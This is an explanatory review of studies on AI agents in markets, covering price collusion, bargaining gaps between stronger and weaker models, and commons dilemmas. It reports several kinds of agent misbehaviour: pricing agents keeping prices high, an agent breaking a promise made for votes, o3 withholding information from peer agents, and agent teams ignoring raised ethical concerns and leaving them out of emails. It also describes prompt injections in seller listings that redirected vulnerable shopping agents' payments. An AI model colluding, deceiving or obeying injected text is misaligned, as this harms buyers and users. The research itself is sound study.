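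In Keppo's experiment, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price, while two impatient ones averaged 1.05, barely above cost. The agents were supposed to pursue profit, but neither price maximises it, and each average comes from only five runs. Telling the patient agents to avoid collusion lowered their average price to 1.04. That helps buyers, but a real firm charging so little could not cover its rent.

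Sellers may also want agents that price low. Bichler and colleagues had the summary-reading agent compete with four conventional learning algorithms for 2,000 rounds. It earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. Buyers kept 72% to 84% of the gains from trade. So firms have a reason to adopt language models even when the models don't raise prices.

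### Why don't the agents undercut each other?

In the repeated game, the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Fish and colleagues looked for this threat in their agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, deleted its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

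So the agents' written plans influence their prices. The effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it comes from just one sentence in one round.

The retaliation that the agents feared was mild. With the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent whose rival had cut its price by 0.10 lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round. If the rival kept its price 0.10 lower permanently, the estimates imply that the agent would eventually lower its own by only about 0.02. Starting from a shared price of 1.80, the rival would still earn about 6% more than before. These estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a harsher response. Lee's agents often didn't retaliate either. After round 30, the Claude and Gemini agents lowered their price in the round after a new undercut only about one time in five.

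High prices that last only because no agent tries a profitable price cut are not an equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues therefore speak of "price regimes" rather than equilibria. The distinction matters for predicting what a more capable agent would do. It might discover that price cuts are profitable and start a price war, or it might learn to punish cuts effectively and make the high price a true equilibrium.

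Another explanation is that the agents explore too little. Suppose an agent in the pricing game has tried the low price only on days when its rival's price was also low. It has earned 2 with the low price and 3 with the high one, so it stays with the high price and never discovers that it could earn 5 by undercutting. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that Q-learning agents can look collusive for this reason, without any threats. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from what other prices would have earned.

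In Lee's tests of language models, every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini, all four sellers stayed there. At that price, more than nine in ten buyers bought nothing, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.70 would have raised its profit about fifteenfold in that round. The agents nevertheless wrote in their notes that the situation was a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

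The way algorithms explore can't explain every high price. Bichler and colleagues paired seven conventional learning algorithms in every combination and gave them ten million rounds with carefully tuned exploration. Prices ended up near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings, but one algorithm stayed close to the price ceiling when it played against itself. The experiment did not include Q-learning, so it does not settle how to interpret Calvano's result.

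Shared training is a third possible cause. Copies of one model may arrive at the same price and easily predict each other's reactions. If that were the main cause, mixing models should lower prices. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and uniform markets. The market with one model from each provider was much more competitive, but that difference is no longer significant after correcting for testing seven mixtures. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who had pairs of sellers choose quantities instead of prices and found that models from different providers colluded about as much as copies of one model.

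Mixing models can raise prices. Gemini starts with high prices and stops cutting them early, which lets Claude settle near the monopoly price with it. In Keppo's experiment, a large and a small DeepSeek model settled at 1.78, almost the same price as two large ones. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent did bring prices down, to between 1.51 and 1.58. These tests are evidence against identical copies being the main cause of high prices. They leave open whether shared training data is the main cause, because models from different companies may have learned from many of the same texts, including textbook warnings against price wars.

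High prices could also come from one vendor that supplies competing sellers. A vendor that sees both firms' data could set both prices for the highest joint profit, as the shared adviser in Shaki's model would, without its agents having to learn anything about each other. Keppo and colleagues mention the American government's case against RealPage, which concerned information sharing between competitors. The experiments in this section don't test whether a shared vendor raises prices, because they all keep the sellers' agents separate. The German result fits this explanation if neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier, but it fits learned punishment equally well.

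The explanations call for different remedies. If agents punish price cuts, limiting what they see of each other's prices should help. If they explore too little, experimenting more would benefit both them and their buyers, at least when prices are as high as 3.00. If a common vendor coordinates them, changing the individual agents would achieve little.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

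Language-model agents settle on prices in far fewer rounds than the agents in the early experiments, which needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Fish's agents reached high prices within 300 rounds, and Lee's Claude agents settled within 10 to 15, so critics can no longer object that no firm would wait for such agents to learn.

Most experiments have only two sellers, and theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number grows. Keppo and colleagues tested up to five sellers and concluded that having more sellers breaks up collusion, but they compared all their prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. As sellers are added, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises. The table uses the right benchmark for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

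| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Markup over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price, and four had about the same markup as two. Five sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds. Their row shows the average of the lowest price in the final round, which understates their typical markup. Agents took longer to settle when there were more sellers, with two needing 195 rounds and four needing 542. Together with Lee's four-seller markets, these results answer the objection for up to four sellers. A marketplace with fifty sellers of the same phone charger may work quite differently.

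The simulated demand is a more serious weakness, and the later studies have barely addressed it. Fish and colleagues varied demand and product quality, and Bichler and colleagues tried identical products, but in all these markets buyers react mechanically to current prices. They don't wait for a sale, haggle or use agents of their own, and no new firm enters when profits are high, though any of these could lower prices. Other missing features could raise them. The researchers prevented their agents from communicating, but Andon Labs (2026) reported that language models colluded when given ways to communicate. Buyers' agents may not help much either if sellers learn to exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit shopping agents' biases.

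Field evidence is still limited. Some comes from the German petrol stations, and Musolff (2022) found price patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that all sellers' prices rise when some have faster pricing technology than others, and that this effect doesn't require threats. Adams and colleagues (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, although firms with growing markups may be more likely to invest in it. None of these studies isolates the effect of language models. Keppo and colleagues judge that firms have started using them for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

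Even good field data would need to be compared with human pricing. The experiments measure prices against a theoretical competitive level, but many human managers charge more than that. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), which found that managers with weaker cognitive skills undercut more often, fought more price wars and earned less than those with stronger skills, who preferred to keep prices high. If agents also keep prices high, buyers would lose most where agents replace managers with weaker skills.

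## Who gains and who loses when agents bargain for people?

A shop's pricing agent usually charges every buyer the same price. When agents bargain, each pair agrees on its own price, so what a person pays can depend on whose agent bargains better.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a test with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude buy and sell for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each had a budget of $100. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

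The company ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Random assignment matters because people who choose a better agent may also own better things. Participants learned only at the end which market was real and how the four differed. Agents in the real, Opus-only market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

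The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
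| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

The median price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is large. So are two extra deals, because the average person took part in only five or six in the real market. In the most striking case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

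The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred their results with Haiku. Those 11 weren't necessarily wrong, since getting a lamp you like may matter more than saving three dollars on it. Anthropic showed participants the results from all four markets for this comparison, but someone who uses an agent in everyday life sees only the deal it made, not the one a better agent might have made. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, warns that this problem will extend to everything people delegate to agents. Evaluators therefore can't rely on users' complaints to reveal that an agent bargains poorly.

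Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the instructions had no statistically significant effect. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less either.

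The participants were volunteers who would see each other at work the next day, so the market was unusually friendly. Anthropic tested only its own models, and it profits if people believe that stronger models get better deals. The price estimates may be too high because they cover only completed deals, and Opus may have found keener buyers rather than bargained better. Random assignment still makes the direction of the effect credible, and Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation. The size of the effect could be quite different among strangers or between a customer and a company.

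### Dividing the gains or destroying them

The combined gain from a trade is called its surplus. If the bike's seller would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80, the surplus is $50. At a price of $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $15. If the seller has a weaker agent that settles for $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $42. The weaker agent costs the seller $27, but the buyer gains the same amount, so the surplus is still $50.

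*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers in supply chains. The agents achieved about 95% of the possible surplus whether the buyer or the seller made the first offer. Buyers got slightly more than half of the surplus on average, but their share varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. When the seller had much more bargaining power, the buyer's share fell to 40%, still well above the 13% or so that standard bargaining theory predicts. However, a company could train its agents to bargain harder.

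Bargaining harder can destroy surplus. In *NegotiationGym* (2025), two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o negotiated the price of a laptop, and a third agent could coach either side between rounds. The buyer's budget was always at least $50 above the seller's minimum, so a deal was possible every time. When only the seller had a coach, the seller's share of the surplus rose, but many negotiations failed, and more value went unclaimed than when only the buyer, both sides or neither side had a coach.

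Bluffing is riskiest when the surplus to be shared is small. If the bike's buyer would pay at most $35, a seller who holds out for $40 loses a sale that would have benefited both. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) therefore separates whether agents reach a deal from how they divide the gains, and tests small, medium and large surpluses.

A weak agent can also reduce the total surplus by choosing the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared the trades in a simulated market, built mostly by researchers at Microsoft, with the best possible set of trades. Anthropic did not make this comparison for its markets. In the larger version of the simulation, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain dishes or services and one or two extras, such as live music. The customers' agents searched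 for sellers, asked questions, received offers and paid.

An order that met all of a customer's wishes was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, the right order is worth $40, and a customer who pays $18 for it gains $22. A customer who wanted live music and pays $15 at a restaurant without it loses $15. The restaurant still receives the $15, but the $40 of value from the right order is lost.

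When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare for customers. Customers did worse when the agents had to find businesses themselves, although the leading commercial models still did better than a customer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

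Agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. In many cases they almost never chose the third. Even in the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Customers lose nothing if all the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues warn that this bias rewards businesses for replying faster rather than for improving their products or prices.

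Some of the simulated businesses tried to manipulate customers' agents by filling their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or prompt injections (text disguised as commands to the agent). These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of them, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. Dishonest sellers would therefore earn most from the customers with the weakest agents.

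AI companies have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date. The market was also static, so customers' agents could not learn which businesses had cheated them, and cheats could not refine their methods. Later test markets include more of what happens around a deal. In *BazaarBench* (2026), agents trade second-hand goods, arrange the handover and rate each other afterwards. In *Diagon* (2026), agents hire one another for tasks over many rounds. One of its measures is how unequal the agents' final balances are, which could show whether a small advantage in each deal compounds.

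### Do agents prefer offers that a machine wrote?

A seller can also lose out before any bargaining starts, if the buyer's agent prefers the way another offer is written. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a language model. Each model saw the pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever text comes first. The table shows how often the models chose the description by GPT-4.

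| Item | When models chose | When people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

With descriptions by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was still large for products (66% against 29%), smaller for papers and absent for films.

If the models preferred GPT-4's descriptions only because they were better written, people should have preferred them about as often. However, the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement. Better writing may therefore explain much of the models' preference for GPT-4's descriptions of papers, but it is a much less convincing explanation for products, where people mostly chose the human description.

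Such a preference means people must pay for a language model or risk being passed over, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". The tax would be heavier if each model favoured its own writing, since a seller would then need the same model as each buyer. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of the original choices. Models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, within the range of chance, and the data make an effect much above 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin declares an interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

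Because buyers' agents share a taste, one model's text can appeal to many of them, but some models write more appealing text than others. Five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%, depending on which model was choosing.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) had eleven models write a cover letter for the same candidate and job. Every AI evaluator gave lower scores to letters from models that run on a user's own computer. Newer models did not always score higher. When the evaluators saw only the letter, GPT-5-mini scored below the older GPT-4o-mini. Some evaluators also favoured letters by their own model, especially when they also saw the candidate's CV. AI evaluators' scores therefore still depend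 on which model wrote the letter, but the study compared only AI-written letters, so it doesn't show whether current models still prefer these to letters written by people.

### When a race for stronger agents wastes money

The estimates from Anthropic's market show how a race could start. The average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, about half of them as a buyer. Using Opus instead of Haiku would bring that person $2.68 more per sale and save $2.45 per purchase, which would be worth about $14 over the week, even without extra deals. But if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel, and the average price would rise by only 23 cents.

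Suppose everyone starts with a free Haiku agent, and Opus costs $10 for the week. The developer spends $4 of that on computing. After paying the $10, each person who upgrades is $4 better off than if they had kept Haiku, whatever the others do. If all 69 upgrade, they pay $690 in total, and their gains and losses from the new prices their agents negotiate cancel out. Choosing an agent is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone ends up $10 worse off than if nobody had upgraded, but anyone who went back to Haiku would lose another $4.

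The developer keeps $414 of the $690 as profit, which is a transfer from the users rather than waste. The other $276 is wasted, because it pays for computing that leaves the traders no better off as a group.

The calculation changes if stronger agents create new trades or prevent bad ones. In Bansal and colleagues' market, a better agent could save a customer from an order worth nothing. Opus's two extra deals per person might be new trades, or Haiku agents might otherwise have made them. In the example, upgrading benefits society if it creates more than $4 of surplus per person.

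The race may slow down if the gains from better models shrink. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, suggest that a "good-enough tier" might then meet most everyday needs. But they point out that people can also gain an advantage by running more agents, which can try many approaches to a task at once. Adding copies of the same agent helps less and less because their results overlap, while a varied group can keep improving as it grows. A race over response speed is harder to stop, because a business that replies second gains little from having become faster.

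### Is a weak agent better than no agent?

For someone who would otherwise not bargain at all, it may make more sense to compare Haiku with no agent than with Opus. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal agents, covers 18 kinds of negotiation. In 13 of them, including medical bills, insurance claims, rent renewals and refunds, the other side is an institution. A hospital's billing office handles such disputes every day, while a patient may not know that the bill is negotiable. If a cheap agent gets her 10% off and an expensive one gets her neighbour 20% off, the gap between them grows, but both are better off than before.

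Anthropic's results offer some support for this view. Friendly instructions did not detectably worsen users' results, so a shy person's agent may bargain as well as a pushy person's. Of the participants who answered the question, 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which found that users' demographic characteristics and prompts affect how well their agents perform. If that holds more widely, agents could preserve some of the differences between good and bad negotiators.

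Cheap agents help people less if the institutions they bargain with improve their agents too. Sharp and colleagues warn that companies' agents could use manipulative sales tactics on a larger scale than any human sales team could. Large firms can also train their agents on data that customers don't have. Widely available consumer agents could counter this by comparing prices and flagging deceptive offers. They could also help people claim public benefits by filling in the forms.

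Fixed prices protect people who bargain badly. If a shop charges everyone $10, a shy customer pays the same as a tough one. If agents start negotiating that price, and customers with strong agents pay $8 while those with weak agents pay $12, the second group is worse off than before. So weak agents are most likely to help where terms are already negotiable but people don't negotiate, and could leave people worse off where bargaining replaces a fixed price.

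The outcome also depends on who gets which agent. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have access to basic agents, but the best ones to remain expensive in the uses where they matter most. Some studies have found that AI tools help less experienced workers most, but those workers were using the tools themselves, and agents that act alone may not have the same effect. People with few other resources will probably also depend more on their agents and suffer more when those agents fail.

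*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a baseline service that gives everyone a decent agent, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Neither is likely to be easy, according to the paper, but it also argues that agents could reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms now have over their users.

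Matching agents by ability could work in a large second-hand market, but everyone would have fewer trading partners. It would do little for the patient, who cannot choose a hospital with a weaker agent after she gets the bill. A baseline agent would help her more, but it would have to resist manipulation better than the weaker models in Bansal and colleagues' tests.

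## What do large populations of agents settle into?

When thousands of agents deal with one another, they can develop common habits, such as a usual price, a standard contract or a norm for how much to take from a shared resource. Baronchelli points out that nobody authorises the terms that become standard across the population, even though users authorise the deals their own agents make.

Such habits could come from the interaction itself, from the goals in the agents' prompts, or from the language model that many of them share. The source affects who can fix a bad habit. A firm can rewrite its agent's prompt and a developer can retrain a model, but no single firm can change how a whole market interacts.

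### How a convention forms

A convention is a choice that works because others make it too, like driving on the right. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied conventions with a naming game. Two agents, picked at random from a population of 24, each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters. Their prompt includes an instruction to maximise their own points but no mention of a wider population.

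At first, most pairs fail to match. An agent that matches its partner nearly always repeats its letter, and one that fails usually switches to its partner's. A letter that becomes slightly more common therefore produces more matches and spreads until every agent uses it. With three of the four models tested, this took at most 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents converged about as quickly.

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas each would win equally often if the agents had no preferences. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, A always won, because single agents already preferred it. When the only options were Q and M, agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first encounters, which is consistent with no preference. But by their third encounter they chose M 56% of the time, and it became the population's favourite.

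This preference came from how the agents responded to failure. When an agent had tried each letter once and failed to match its partner both times, it returned to its first letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q.

Ashery and colleagues describe these agents as individually unbiased, but only their first choices are. Every copy of the model leans toward M once it has a history, and interaction both supplies the histories and magnifies the preference. In principle, an evaluator could discover this by showing a single agent every possible history. With five remembered encounters, there are 1,024 possible histories for two letters but 10 billion for ten, so with ten letters it is much easier to run the whole population.

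A small group can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues started with populations that had only used one letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to convert everyone else. With language models, the required share ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had to displace. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q for M without any committed agents.

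A company that runs many agents might try to spread its preferred contract terms in this way. But the letters in the game are all equally good, so the experiment does not show whether agents would adopt a convention that is worse for them. The agents tried to match because the prompt rewarded it. Each population also consisted of copies of one model from 2023 or 2024, and a mixed population might have no common preference to amplify.

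### Who overfishes?

How much each agent takes from a shared resource usually matters much more than which letter wins. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

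The five agents can each catch 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80, then to 40, and runs out in the third month. Each agent is still tempted to take more, because it keeps all of any extra ton it catches. That extra ton makes the stock 2 tons smaller the next month, but if all five share the loss equally, the agent loses only 0.4 tons.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five each in a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river scenario that all follow the same arithmetic. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most smaller models never did. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit reduced GPT-4o's survival rate to 33%.

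Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Another remedy was to have agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a principle Piatti and colleagues take from theories of moral thinking. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt for this told agents how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Agents may therefore have done better because the prompt gave them this limit, rather than because they reasoned more morally.

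GovSim's models are now at least two generations old, and later studies have found conflicting results on whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate more or less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each and had them decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among a group's members. With all seven in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it gives, but if everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

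Conventional models gave 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, reasoning models gave 5.4 to 12.6, and people in a similar experiment gave 18.3. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The human players punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

The same data give a reason to doubt the title's claim that reasoning makes models selfish. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens with little reasoning, 11.1 with a medium amount and 12.6 with a lot, although the last figure comes from a single run. If reasoning itself made models selfish, o3-mini should have given less as it reasoned more. The models in the two groups also differed in other parts of their training.

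Newer models don't divide this way. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four one-round social dilemmas. The five recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off, almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a game like the common-pot game, where it mostly kept its money.

Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, which explains a lot here. Defecting always does that in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so the recent models followed their instructions correctly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had deliberately given their agents no goal, leaving the models to supply one.

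Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The cooperative GPT-4o disappeared from the population. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from universal cooperation, the average payoff fell from 7% to 2%. So even if some developers train generous models, those models may not last in a market where users look only at their own results.

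Telling agents to help the group does not reliably solve the problem. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Sending information carried no penalty, and the researchers prompted every agent to cooperate and maximise total revenue. To find out why groups fell short, they automated either the requests for information or the replies. The table shows how many tasks four of the eight models completed, as a share of the number completed with perfect play.

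| Model | No automation | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When replies were automated, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could handle the tasks. When requests were automated instead, it only had to answer them and submit finished work, but it still did badly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests without automation and did worse when requests were automated, so the automation itself may have changed its behavior. Giving the sender a small bonus for each truthful reply helped the models that had been withholding information.

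Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

### Survival by expelling members

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models in the fishing lake scenario. Each agent now needs 7 units of fish per round, and it starves and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs, such as catch limits or fines, and vote on them. A run succeeds if the group lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. The table shows the share of successes in 40 runs of each kind.

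| Fish supply | What the agents could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for all five | Discussion only | 52.5% |
| Enough for all five | Discussion and laws | 75% |
| Too little for all five | Discussion only | 0% |
| Too little for all five | Discussion and laws | 2.5% |
| Too little for all five | Laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too little for all five | Laws and a reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |

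Laws seemed to help when there were enough fish, but the improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. When fish were scarce, reasoning and a reserve each raised the success rate to 11 out of 40 runs. All the successful groups that reasoned did so by expelling members. With the reserve, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

Both outcomes count as successes because Rehm's measure counts expelled agents separately from starved ones. GovSim's survival rate is even less demanding because it records only whether the resource lasted. An evaluator who looked at either number alone would miss what happened to the expelled agents' users, if they had any.

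### Trade that nobody asked for

Researchers built the dilemma into all these games. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether agents would start trading and lending without being told to. They put six agents, built on GPT or DeepSeek models, in each of 24 simulated worlds for 25 days. Agents used energy every day and every time they called their model, and those that ran out were eliminated. They could gain more by solving computer-security puzzles, but only three were available each day. They could also send messages, give energy away and elect a leader, who in most of the worlds assigned the puzzles.

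In a separate test world with no puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but never transferred any energy. In the 12 main worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers. In 34 cases the recipient had too little energy for the next day, and 32 of those transfers gave it enough. Agents also made loans, and they promised puzzles in return for votes. One agent won an election with such a promise, gave the puzzle to someone else and later admitted breaking its promise.

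Zhang and Shang tested whether the leader's power mattered by comparing worlds where the leader assigned the puzzles with worlds where the leader was a figurehead and a computer assigned them at random. Real power made the agents more unequal and led leaders to give themselves more work. But there were fewer days when no puzzles were assigned, and the longest time an agent went without a puzzle fell from about 5.7 days to 4.2.

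The contrast with the puzzle-free world suggests that agents need something to produce before they trade. But there was only one such world, and agents in two of the 12 main worlds also made no transfers. The researchers gave the agents a way to transfer energy, a reason to need it and a system of elections, and the models had already learned about loans, bargains and political promises from human writing. The experiment therefore shows which conditions prompt agents to use this knowledge, but it doesn't show how an economy would arise without it.

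METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a test had organised among themselves. Baronchelli notes that those agents had a single owner, whereas agents in a market would belong to many people and organisations.

### When agents move together

As in the coffee example, the errors of identical copies add up instead of cancelling out. Similar choices help when agents need to match, as in the naming game, but do harm when agents would do better to spread out, as on the two roads. An evaluator cannot detect the problem by testing one agent, because a copy on its own may behave just like an independent agent.

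Most real populations lie somewhere between independent agents and exact copies. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones. The average error of N agents then varies as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent agents. For a million agents with a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about ten. This is how, in Baronchelli's words, a market with millions of participants can "behave like a handful".

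Using models from several companies would help only if the models differ enough. Baronchelli cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found that different language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. Models that give similar answers may still trade differently, but the result is consistent with Lee's finding that mixing models did not reliably lower prices.

Agents that aren't copies of one another can also drive each other to extremes. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that tracked each other, and Baronchelli reports that the price of a biology textbook reached $23,698,655.93. This could happen if one program always charged 99% of the other's price, while the other always charged 127% of the first one's. Each rule looks harmless by itself, but together they would raise both prices by about 26% each round, and a $50 book would pass $23 million in fewer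 than 60 rounds.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a large automated selling programme interacted with high-frequency traders, and American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. These programs were much simpler than today's AI agents and followed different rules from one another, so the crash is a precedent for fast feedback between machines but not for the effects of a shared model. In a market of similar agents, both problems could occur at once, because the agents would start selling together and then react together to the falling prices.

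### Separating the interaction from the prompt and the model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of its copies on the same 12 tasks, to isolate the effect of interaction. In each task, profit conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, the AI acted as a consultancy for clients with problems like those that had led real companies to break American law, such as how to raise a bank's profits. In the other two, it wrote software to recommend news, where false stories attract more views, or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

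The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 is the newer of the two models.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Intensive care | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

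Teams of Opus 4.1 served the business better than single agents did, but behaved less ethically, in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consulting tasks, but that explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap on those tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

The teams' messages suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, ignored the ethical side of the whole task. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues often ignored them and then left them off emails.

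The interaction did not have this effect with every model. The gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The teams also shared one goal, unlike agents that compete in a market. The result still matters for markets because a company's bargaining "agent" may itself be a team.

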